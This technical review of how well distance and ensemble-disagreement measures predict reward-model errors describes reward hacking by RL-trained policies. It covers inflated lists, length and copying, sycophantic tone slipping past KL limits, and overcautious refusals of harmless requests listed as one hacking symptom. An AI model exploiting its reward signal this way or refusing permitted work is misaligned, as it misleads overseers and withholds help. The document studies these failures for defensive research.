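Yu and colleagues also prove that caution improves best-of-N in a simplified setting with linear rewards, where the expected gain in true reward grows at least in proportion to √(log N). They acknowledge that their assumptions about the policy, the predictor, and the true and learned rewards are strong. The theorem therefore shows that the method can work, but doesn't guarantee that it will for a particular reward model.

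### The leverage bound

The most direct link between distance and error comes from the reward head. Suppose the reward model's score is z'θ̂, where θ̂ is the head's vector of weights, and the true reward is z'θ* for some ideal weights θ*. The error in the weights is Δ = θ̂ − θ*, so the error in the score is z'Δ.

Next, summarise the training data in a matrix:

M = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢ',

where the sum runs over all the training responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes M invertible. M is large in directions that the training embeddings cover well.

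The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Applying it to M^(−1/2)z and M^(1/2)Δ gives

|z'Δ| ≤ √(z'M⁻¹z) × √(Δ'MΔ).

The first factor is the leverage score, which is large if z points in a direction that the training data barely cover. The second is the size of the weight error in the norm of M, and it is the same for every output. Multiplying it out shows what it measures:

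Δ'MΔ = λ‖Δ‖² + Σ (zᵢ'Δ)².

Apart from the small λ term, this is the sum of the squared errors on the training responses. If that sum is small, the reward model can't be badly wrong about a new response whose embedding is a modest combination of directions the training data covers well, though it can be in directions the data lacks.

Leverage is related to Mahalanobis distance, but there are two important differences. One is that leverage depends on how much data there is. Suppose the reference set in the earlier example contained 100 responses. Ignoring λ, M is diag(2900, 25). The leverage score is 0.15 for A and 0.31 for B, so B is farther away by both measures. With 400 responses that had the same mean and covariance, both leverage scores would halve, while the Mahalanobis distances would stay the same.

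Leverage also measures distance from the origin instead of the mean. An embedding of (0, 0) is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, which makes it fairly unusual, but its leverage is zero. Zero is correct if the linear assumption holds, because a linear head gives (0, 0) a score of zero whatever its weights are.

Zhang and colleagues extend the bound to neural networks. Their theorem says that, with probability 1 − δ,

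|r*(x,y) − r̂(x,y)| ≤ b √(z'M⁻¹z) + constant,

where r* is the true reward, r̂ is the reward model's score, and b grows as δ shrinks. The theorem requires three further things:

- The network must be infinitely wide. In this limit, training a network is much like fitting a linear model with fixed features.
- The matrix of similarities between inputs in that linear model, called the neural tangent kernel, must be positive definite. Roughly, no input's features can be an exact combination of the others'.
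- The bound needs an added constant, because errors can also come from the layers below the reward head.

Real language models are finite, but Zhang and colleagues defend the first two assumptions by citing earlier work that used similar ones to analyse fine-tuning and got good results. They omit the constant when comparing outputs because it adds the same amount to every output's ceiling on error. But the errors that the constant covers can differ between outputs, so an output with a higher ceiling does not necessarily have a larger error.

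In practice, Zhang and colleagues also choose b by trial. They tried four values of b² between 1 and 15, looking for one that kept uncertainty stable during training and maximized the policy's validation reward. When b is chosen this way, the probability that the bound holds is no longer known. The relative leverage of two outputs doesn't depend on b, however. Once you have M⁻¹, calculating a leverage score in a 4,096-dimensional embedding takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than running the reward model.

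### Ranking depends on a difference

A reward model ranks two responses with embeddings z₁ and z₂ by the difference between their scores, (z₁ − z₂)'θ̂. By the same argument, the error in this score difference is at most √(Δ'MΔ) times the leverage score of z₁ − z₂.

This can reverse the conclusion you would draw from the two responses separately. Suppose M = diag(100, 1), so the training data cover the horizontal direction much better than the vertical one.

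| Pair of responses | Leverage of each response | Leverage of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) and (4, 5) | about 5.0 | 0.1 |
| (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5) | about 0.7 | 1.0 |

The responses in the first pair are about seven times as far from the training data as those in the second, but the data determine their ranking ten times as precisely. Both responses in the first pair share the same unfamiliar feature, so the reward model's error on that feature cancels out when they are compared, and they differ only in a direction that the data cover well. The responses in the second pair differ only in the direction that the data cover poorly.

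For example, the first pair could be two answers in a rare language, one clearly more helpful than the other. The second could be two ordinary English answers that differ in a subtle way the judges seldom had to consider.

The same issue arises in the training data, because a preference label also depends only on the difference between two responses. Suppose one coordinate equals 10 in every training response. A matrix that sums individual embeddings, like Zhang and colleagues', will be very large in this direction, so the direction will count as well covered in the leverage score. But the coordinate cancels in every comparison, so the labels contain no information about its weight. The reward model could then be badly wrong about a new response where the coordinate is 4.

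This is also a gap in the theorem. Zhang and colleagues bound the weight error using an existing result about problems where each observation depends on a single feature vector. For preference data, that vector is the difference between two embeddings. The result therefore supports using a matrix built from differences, but generally not one built from individual responses.

### The Bayesian linear head

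A Bayesian linear head does use differences in its matrix. It starts with a Gaussian prior, under which each weight is probably near zero, and updates it on the preference labels. The exact result has no simple formula, so the method uses the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian distribution centred on the best-fitting weights. Its covariance is H⁻¹, where

H = λI + Σ wᵢ (zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)'.

Here zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in pair i. If the model gives the preferred response probability p, then wᵢ is p(1 − p). This weight is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.045 when they are three points apart, so a pair with very different scores adds little information. *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out to save computation.

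The uncertainty of a score, √(z'H⁻¹z), has the same form as leverage, but it is the standard deviation of the score given the prior and the labels. It therefore estimates the typical size of the error rather than only an upper bound on it.

*RewardUQ* calculates this uncertainty for each response separately, though, and counts a ranking as confident only if the two scores' intervals don't overlap. If H were diag(100, 1) and each interval extended one standard deviation either way, the scores of (5, 5) and (4, 5) would have to differ by about 10 for the ranking to count as confident, even though the standard deviation of their difference is 0.1. The method is cautious, because the uncertainty of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate uncertainties, but it can treat rankings that the data determine well as uncertain.

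Even if the Bayesian model were exactly right, leverage would predict individual errors imperfectly. If the errors of two scores are independent and one has twice the standard deviation of the other, the more uncertain score has the larger error only 70% of the time.

The chance of mis-ranking two responses also depends on the size of the predicted lead. If one response leads by 0.05 and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.1, there is a 31% chance that the true order is the reverse. If the lead in a more distant pair is 3 and the standard deviation is 1, the chance is about 0.1%, even though the uncertainty is ten times as large.

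### Gaussian processes

A leverage score in the original embedding grows in proportion to the length of z, and it can't detect a gap between two clusters that lie in the same direction. Gaussian processes deal with both problems. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the usual version assumes that two inputs have similar outputs if their embeddings are close:

similarity = exp(−‖z₁ − z₂‖² / 2).

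Suppose there is one training example whose true value is known exactly, and the initial variance is 1. At distance s from the example, the remaining variance is 1 − exp(−s²). It is 0 at the example itself, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. It then levels off at 1, because the example provides no useful information that far away.

An exact Gaussian process takes too much computation on large datasets. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) approximates it with random features. The method multiplies the embedding by a fixed random matrix, adds a random shift, and takes the cosine of each number to get a feature vector φ. It then fits a Bayesian linear model to φ. The variance is φ'Sφ, where S⁻¹ is the identity matrix plus a weighted sum of φφ' over the training data. This is again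 a squared leverage score, but these features make it behave like distance from the nearest data.

Xu and colleagues apply this method to preference pairs. Because their reward model takes both responses at once, each pair has a single embedding. The model divides its raw estimate of the score difference by

u = √(1 + λφ'Sφ),

where λ is a scaling factor. This pulls its predictions for unfamiliar pairs towards 50-50. For example, a raw difference of 3 means a 95% preference if u is 1, but only a 73% preference if u is 3. Distance therefore affects the confidence of a prediction but not which response wins.

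Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for moving towards 50-50. If the labels outside the training domain could be anything, you minimise the worst-case squared error of your probabilities by trusting the model inside the domain and giving every label the same probability outside it. But this strategy assumes the worst about unfamiliar data. The chat-trained reward models of Razin and colleagues did well on code, for example, so ignoring their rankings there would have discarded useful information.

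### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling limits the error but doesn't determine it, so a pair of responses with a lower ceiling can have a larger error. With M = diag(100, 1) again and a weight error of Δ = (0.1, 0), √(Δ'MΔ) is 1. For two responses that differ by (0, 1), the ceiling is 1 but the actual error is 0. For two that differ by (1, 0), the ceiling and the actual error are both 0.1.

The bound also assumes that the embedding can express the true reward. If the true reward is z'θ* plus some amount ρ that no linear head can capture, the bound on the error rises by |ρ|. Leverage doesn't measure ρ, and more comparisons of the same kind may not reduce it. For example, a correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign may have almost the same embedding. The leverage of their difference is then close to zero, but the reward model gives them almost the same score even though one proof is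 wrong.

Liu and colleagues require both a Gaussian process at the output and earlier layers that keep different inputs apart. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this separation. In their tests on two-dimensional data, a network with a Gaussian-process output but no constraint on its earlier layers was still too confident in some areas far from the training data. They suggest that the network had discarded information that wasn't needed to classify the training examples.

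The proposed remedy, spectral normalisation, limits how much each layer can stretch its input. In networks such as transformers, each block adds an update to its input. If no update changes by more than α times the change in its input, with α below 1, then a stack of n blocks multiplies the distance between two inputs by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. Because the lower factor is above zero, different inputs can't end up with identical embeddings.

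But the guarantee is weak for deep networks. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, two inputs that start one unit apart could end up anywhere from 0.0002 to 130 units apart. Language models of the size now used for reward modelling often have 30 or more blocks, which makes the range far wider. Xu and colleagues also constrain only one linear layer in each transformer block, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover their reward model.

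## How well does disagreement among reward models predict error?

Disagreement among reward models predicts error only slightly better than chance. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found a rank correlation of at most 0.36 between disagreement and error. Disagreement is a natural alternative to distance because measuring it requires only several reward models' scores for the same output, not a reference set or embeddings. Disagreement among reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well means the comparisons didn't determine the output's score, but reward models can also agree on a wrong score.

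### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models, called members, trained for the same task. Its disagreement about an output is usually the variance or standard deviation of the members' scores. *RewardUQ* describes ensembles as the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

The simplest way to make the members differ is to vary the random seed. All members start from the same pretrained language model, but each gets its own random reward head and sees the data in a different order. Resampling the data makes them differ more. Gleave and Irving randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2, separately for each member, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons.

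An ensemble takes less compute and storage if its members share one language model and differ only in small parts that are trained separately. These parts can be heads on a frozen embedding, or adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the language model's layers. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, put ten linear heads on one copy of Gemma-2B. This took about 9 GB of disk space, while ten full copies would have taken about 90 GB. Pretraining a separate language model for each member takes the most compute.

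Members of an ensemble can fit the training data equally well and still disagree on other pairs, because the training comparisons don't determine every weight. Suppose the better answer in every training pair is one unit more accurate and one unit longer. A member that gives accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0 predicts an 88% preference for the better answer, and so does a member with those weights swapped. On a new pair where the more accurate answer is shorter, the two members rank the answers in opposite orders. Their disagreement correctly indicates that the training data doesn't determine which answer is better.

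But length may be easier to read from the pretrained embedding than accuracy. If every member learns to rely on length, they will all choose the longer, less accurate answer with 88% confidence and no disagreement. The leverage of the difference between the two answers is large whether or not the members disagree, because the more accurate answer was never the shorter one in a training pair.

Another weakness of linear heads on a shared embedding is that they all end up the same if they train for long enough on the same data with a small penalty on large weights, because the training loss then has a single lowest point. Banerjee and colleagues trained theirs for half a pass through the data, so some of the disagreement may be left over from the random starting weights.

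### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out exactly which part of the error disagreement can measure. In the simplest version, each member's score is the true quality of the response plus an error c that all members share and an error u that is the member's own. If these errors are independent and there are J members, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

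expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J.

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. The table compares two ensembles of five members each, and every member has an error variance of 1.25.

| | Shared variance | Own variance | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 1 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.2 |
| No shared errors | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

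The members of the second ensemble disagree five times as much as those of the first, but their average score has less than a quarter of the error variance. High disagreement can therefore be a sign that averaging works well.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other statistic calculated from the scores can reveal the shared error. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Telling the two cases apart requires outside information, such as an exact check of the answer, or further assumptions about the errors.

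Disagreement can fail to predict error even when the reward models share no errors. If the models' errors are independent and Gaussian, with the same variance for every output, then the average of the errors is statistically independent of their spread. Outputs with high disagreement would then have no larger errors than the rest. Disagreement is useful only if whatever raises it on some outputs also makes the average score less accurate on those outputs.

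### A direct test on summaries

Gleave and Irving trained reward models on human comparisons of 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries and tested them on 50,719 pairs. They also tested them on 2,284 pairs of news summaries to measure the effect of distribution shift. Their language models had 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random head, and they then trained all its layers.

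They first tested whether disagreement helps choose which comparisons people should label, a technique called active learning. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and picked one to label, until it had 4,096 labels. One rule picked the comparison with the most variance in the members' predicted preference probabilities. Another picked the comparison closest to 50-50, and a third picked the one that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None of these rules did significantly better than picking at random on either Reddit or news summaries.

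This may have happened because disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty, because the rules used it badly, or because all comparisons might be about equally informative. To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving needed to know the true probability that a judge would prefer each summary, which a single human label doesn't provide. They therefore trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew random labels from this "oracle", trained new ensembles on a subset of the data, and measured the KL divergence between each prediction and the oracle's.

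The Spearman correlation between disagreement and this error was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data seemed to help slightly, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain the failure of active learning. Their reward models' probabilities were nonetheless well calibrated, so this is another case where good calibration doesn't help to find errors.

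If disagreement and error are related roughly like two correlated Gaussian variables, a correlation of 0.36 means that when you pick two comparisons at random, the one with more disagreement has the larger error about 62% of the time.

As with leverage, even a perfect uncertainty estimate would predict individual errors imperfectly. If errors are Gaussian and their standard deviations typically differ from the middle value by a factor of about 1.6, knowing every standard deviation exactly would give a correlation of only about 0.4. We therefore can't tell from the correlation of 0.36 how much a better uncertainty estimate would help. At that correlation, sorting these comparisons by disagreement would find large errors only somewhat faster than chance.

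Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared pretrained model caused this result. Fine-tuning on a small dataset leaves each member close to that starting point, so the members stay similar. In earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games, which didn't have this problem, using disagreement to choose which examples to label had helped in about three quarters of tasks. But Gleave and Irving did not vary the pretraining to test their explanation.

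They also suggest that an ensemble of thousands might be good enough, because the correlation rose with the number of members. This seems optimistic, because adding members makes the measurement of disagreement more precise without making disagreement a better guide to error. If scores are Gaussian, the relative standard error of the estimated variance is 100% with 3 members and already down to 22% with 42.

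### Separate pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues did vary the pretraining. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Within each size, they changed only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and checking whether summaries are factually consistent with their source. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

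The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. For example, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

The reward models diverged on responses selected for high reward. When one reward model scored a response highest among several, the other models gave that response a lower score, and models from other pretraining runs scored it lowest. In both the Reddit and dialogue tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their top score to different responses, out of 16 per prompt, more than half the time. The rank correlation between reward models' scores fell during reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was lower between models from different pretraining runs.

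This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model hides some of the uncertainty. But it doesn't show whether disagreement can identify individual bad scores.

To stop the arbitrary constant for each prompt from distorting the median, minimum and standard deviation across members, Eisenstein and colleagues added the penalty mentioned earlier to the loss for each training pair:

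η (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))²,

where η is a small positive number. A member that would have scored the two responses 7 and 6 is pushed towards 0.5 and −0.5, and so is one that would have scored them 2 and 1. The penalty applies only to training pairs, though, so the members' levels could still drift apart on unfamiliar prompts.

Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single reward models, and pretraining the members separately helped further. A larger T5 model compared Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-N with summaries from the starting policy. With the largest reward models, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when the choice came from an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and 90% when the members were pretrained separately.

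Most of this benefit seems to come from averaging. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their mean helped slightly with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, but the plain mean was usually the best method or close to it. If disagreement were good at identifying bad responses, subtracting it should have helped more.

Ensembles also failed to prevent several kinds of reward hacking. About 8% of the dialogue responses in the preference data were in list format, but roughly 50% were after reinforcement learning, both with the full ensemble as the reward model and with each of three members used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post, although judges had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. Optimising for factual consistency made news summaries shorter and less likely to include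 numbers.

In each case, the members had learned similar preferences and extended them far beyond the training data. Suppose five members add 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 points for each extra sentence, although the extra sentences are worthless. Ten extra sentences would add 10 points to the average score but only about 0.8 to the standard deviation, so subtracting the standard deviation would leave over 9 points of false reward. Disagreement grows with length here, but it is much smaller than the error.

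### Why another experiment was more favourable

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, concluded that ensembles can practically eliminate overoptimization. They used the proxy-gold design of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seed. They trained proxies both on labels that matched the gold scores exactly and on labels with 25% reversed to imitate disagreement between human judges.

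The study compared three ways to combine the scores of an ensemble's reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles achieved about 30% more gold reward than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when they were noisy. As N increased, gold reward never fell with the lowest-score or variance-penalty methods, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

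In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation on their own but prevented it only with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced the gold reward.

Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning. When the policy optimised the plain mean, the variance of the members' scores nearly tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew 2.5-fold. Subtracting the variance from the reward limited the rise to about 20%. Optimising the mean therefore moved the policy towards responses that the members disagreed about, and penalising this disagreement improved the gold reward. This is good evidence that disagreement contains some information about error, but the experiment compared whole policies and didn't test whether disagreement predicts the error on each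 response.

Several differences could explain why Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic:

- **Label noise.** Randomly reversed labels have nothing to do with the text, so the mistakes they cause probably vary between members and partly cancel. Human judges make mistakes with a pattern, such as liking slightly longer summaries, and every member can learn the pattern.
- **The standard of truth.** If the gold model overvalues lists, a policy that writes too many lists isn't making an error by its standard. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and inspected the outputs for specific changes. Their second judge, which had not seen the preference data, also revealed more reward hacking than the T5 judge did.
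- **Length of training.** Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues mostly followed each policy for 3,000 steps, which may have given it less time to exploit errors.

The two sets of results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both, ensembles usually did better than single reward models, but reinforcement learning could still exploit an ensemble's errors.

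### Newer ensembles

Banerjee and colleagues measured disagreement among their ten heads on four parts of RewardBench. The table shows the average variance, across heads, of the score for the better response and of the score difference between the better and worse responses.

| | Variance of score | Variance of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
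| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Chat has the lowest disagreement by the first measure and the highest by the second. If the heads' errors on the two responses were independent, the difference would have roughly twice the variance of a single score. For reasoning pairs, the difference has about a fiftieth of that variance, so almost all of the apparent disagreement cancels when the responses are compared. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which appears to be another version of the same work, describes the disagreement as meaningful variance in learned preferences. That description fits some chat pairs but not most reasoning pairs.

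Even the variance of the score difference can be misleading. RewardBench's Chat-Hard pairs were chosen to be difficult, yet the heads disagreed about them only a third as much as about ordinary chat pairs. Easy pairs can have more variance because their score differences are larger. If the heads all prefer the same response by margins ranging from 4 to 8 points, the variance is high even though they agree on which response is better. Using the variance of preference probabilities, as Gleave and Irving did, largely avoids this problem.

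Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether disagreement can make reinforcement learning safer. They trained 20 heads on a shared Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Each run used one head as the reward and estimated the variance from the other 19. Ordinary training left a policy with 7 billion parameters worse than it started in 28% to 64% of cases, depending on how far the policy could move. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the reward lowered this range only slightly, to 27% to 62%. Centring the rewards and then dividing them by the variance lowered it to between 5% and 7%. The gains were smaller for a policy with 1.4 billion parameters.

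The contrast may arise because subtracting a tenth of a small variance hardly changes the reward, whereas the effect of division depends on how the variances compare with one another. The large reduction in risk suggests that the variances contained useful information, but division could also help just by shrinking extreme rewards. Repeating the experiment with the variances shuffled between responses would separate these explanations.

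Banerjee and colleagues tested this method in simulations where they knew the true variances. Compared with ignoring uncertainty, variance estimates from five ensemble members reduced the risk, but estimates from three increased it.

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where they could check answers exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score across the five reward models gave a correct answer on 12 problems. Penalising uncertainty gave 13, a difference well within chance. The test has little statistical power because only 3% of the language model's answers were correct.

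In another experiment, four reward models protected against error only about as well as an estimated 1.5 independent ones. But errors were measured against a fifth reward model, whose own mistakes would look like errors that all four shared, so the true number could be higher.

In a broader comparison, *RewardUQ* trained ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, a dropout method and the Bayesian linear head on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but not all. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the embedding fixed improved considerably when they started from an existing reward model instead of a general language model.

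Its main score rewards confident correct rankings and penalises confident wrong ones, so it measures error prediction more directly than a policy's final reward does. But the score also depends on accuracy. A reward model that reported no uncertainty would score 0.62 if it ranked 90% of pairs correctly and 0.40 if it ranked 80% correctly, where 1 is the best possible score. A high score therefore doesn't show that an ensemble's members disagree more about the pairs it gets wrong.

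All the methods also had well-calibrated confidence bounds, but the calibration test is weak. It counts an error only when the true frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would pass easily.

### Variance learned by a single model

Some reward models output a variance as well as a score. They treat the reward of each response as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution, with mean r and variance s², and learn both numbers from the preference labels. The predicted preference is then the average of

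σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y') + ε),

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance s²(x,y) + s²(x,y'). More noise pulls the prediction towards 50-50. A score difference of 3 with a noise variance of 20 gives about the same 73% preference as a difference of 1 with no noise.

Unlike disagreement, this variance mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. Training increases it where labels conflict with the predicted scores, because a prediction closer to 50-50 has a lower loss there. If judges split evenly over jokes, the model can learn a high variance for jokes, no matter how many labels it has. The members of a good ensemble would disagree little about jokes, because they would all have learned that the split is even.

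On outputs unlike its training data, the variance a reward model predicts is an extrapolation, just like the score. For example, a model trained only on English has no labels that would teach it to give Korean answers a high variance.

A learned variance could still predict measured ranking errors, because a reward model often disagrees with the label on a pair that splits human judges. But it would be a poor way to choose which comparisons to label. Picking the comparisons closest to 50-50 failed in Gleave and Irving's experiment, and they suspect it failed because label noise varied greatly between comparisons and often obscured the uncertainty that more labels could reduce.

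## Does distance grow when outputs are selected for high reward?

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N usually move outputs away from what the policy normally produces, and the average gap between proxy and gold reward usually grows with that distance. But most experiments measure distance from the policy's ordinary outputs instead of the reward model's training data. Some distance scores may also work by detecting bad answers rather than the reward model's errors.

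### Gold reward as the policy moves

The coarsest measure of distance is the KL divergence of the optimised policy from its starting point. Gao and colleagues take its square root, d, and find that two simple curves describe the gold reward R well:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own fitted constants α and β. In the best-of-N curve, α is the initial slope and β controls how soon the curve turns down. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at d = 2.5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Larger reward models have a smaller β, so a policy can move further before gold reward falls.

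Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

Best-of-N has a KL divergence that depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula above gives 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. To derive it, let u be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that score lower than a given response. Best-of-N makes that response N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the log of this factor over the selected responses gives the formula.

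The derivation doesn't depend on the content of the responses or the accuracy of the reward model, so a perfect reward model would produce the same KL divergence as one that assigned each response an arbitrary fixed score.

The curves therefore can't show which outputs the reward model scores wrongly. In best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence at a given N is the same for every prompt. The nearest equivalent for a single response is the log of N × u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of sampled responses that the reward model scores lower, so at a given N it depends only on how the reward model ranks the response. In reinforcement learning, you can divide a response's probability after training by its probability before, but this ratio is high for any response that training has made more likely, good or bad.

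### Why gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on pairs of outputs from the starting policy. In their experiment, moving away from that policy therefore also meant moving away from the reward models' training data, which isn't always true. Even so, a growing gap between proxy and gold reward doesn't show that distance causes the errors.

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are Gaussian with mean zero. A response with proxy reward r then has an expected gold reward of

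r × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the gold reward has variance 3 and the noise has variance 1, each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to only 0.75 extra points of gold reward on average. Selecting for higher proxy reward therefore widens the gap between the two, even though the noise is unrelated to distance from the training data.

However, gold reward never falls in this model, so the actual fall needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs leaving the reward model's training distribution. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding longer outputs after the extra length has stopped helping.

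This is plausible, but they didn't measure how far individual outputs were from the training data. They also acknowledge that the noise may not fit the simple model's assumptions. If the reward model made rare but very large errors on familiar outputs, strong selection would favour those outputs, and gold reward would drop back towards its starting level even without unfamiliar text.

If unfamiliarity is the cause, collecting new comparisons on the policy's current outputs should help. Gao and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

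k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The last term is the gain from the new comparisons. They left this prediction for future work to test.

### The same divergence with different errors

Policies with the same KL divergence can have very different errors. Reinforcement learning reaches a given gold reward at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N does, and its gold reward also starts to fall at a higher KL divergence. The two methods look more alike when Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence.

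Even within reinforcement learning, KL divergence doesn't determine the reward model's error. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but didn't measurably change the gold reward. Policies trained with the penalty therefore had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than policies trained without it at the same divergence.

KL divergence counts every change in the policy's probabilities, whether or not it affects the reward. A policy can therefore have a large KL divergence just from changing its wording in ways the reward model ignores, and it can exploit the reward model with only a small one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that severe over-optimisation routinely occurs even under strict KL limits, because a policy can adopt something like a sycophantic tone with little increase in KL divergence.

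For example, suppose 8% of a policy's responses contain lists, and training raises this to 50% without changing anything else. The KL divergence is

0.5 log(0.5/0.08) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.92) ≈ 0.6,

about the same as for best-of-4. The reward-model ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues encouraged an increase of roughly this size, so a policy can pick up a noticeable bad habit while its KL divergence stays small.

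The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence. The closer fit makes the curve more useful for deciding when to stop training, but it is not evidence about where a particular reward model fails.

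### Outliers in a compressed layer

Distance in an embedding can at least differ between two responses to the same prompt. Miao and colleagues measure it in the compressed layer of their reward model, which has 128 or 256 coordinates. For each response, the model produces a mean m and a standard deviation s for every coordinate, draws a random value from that Gaussian, and passes the values to a small network that calculates the reward. The loss for a preference pair is

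−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) + c(K⁺ + K⁻),

where c is a constant, usefully set to 0.1. K⁺ and K⁻ are the KL divergences of the two responses' Gaussians from a standard one, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each coordinate contributes

½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

A coordinate with m = 0 and s = 1 has no penalty, but its value is pure noise, unrelated to the response. With m = 2 and s = 0.1, the value is precise and the penalty is 3.8. The model therefore learns to keep information only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh the penalty.

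Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, had already found that outliers appear in this layer when a policy over-optimises. The later study measures how far these outliers are from the starting policy's responses, using Mahalanobis distance.

To identify reward hacking, Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 each prompt and response and asked whether the response met any of three criteria:

- it severely repeats itself;
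- it refuses a harmless request out of excessive caution;
- it drifts far from the question.

They tested policies built on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from 15 datasets. They report that in all 60 combinations of model and dataset, the hacked responses had much larger distances than the normal ones, which stayed close to the starting policy's responses. They plot the distances but give no AUROC or detection rate for this result, so it is hard to say how many hacked responses a given threshold would catch or how many normal ones it would flag.

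They also tracked the share of outliers, meaning responses beyond the 1% threshold of their chi-squared test. It was low early in reinforcement learning and rose sharply later. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate against its starting point, as judged by GPT-4, also fell late in training. Stopping training according to the share of outliers gave a better policy than using a KL penalty. These results are good evidence that average distance can warn of over-optimisation during a training run.

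The evidence about individual reward errors is weaker, because GPT-4 labelled responses as bad in one of three ways without seeing their rewards, whether or not the reward model had overvalued them. Text that meets two of the three criteria, repetition and irrelevance, is also likely to look unusual in almost any embedding. A fluent, relevant answer with a false claim would not count as hacked, even if the reward model gave it a very high score.

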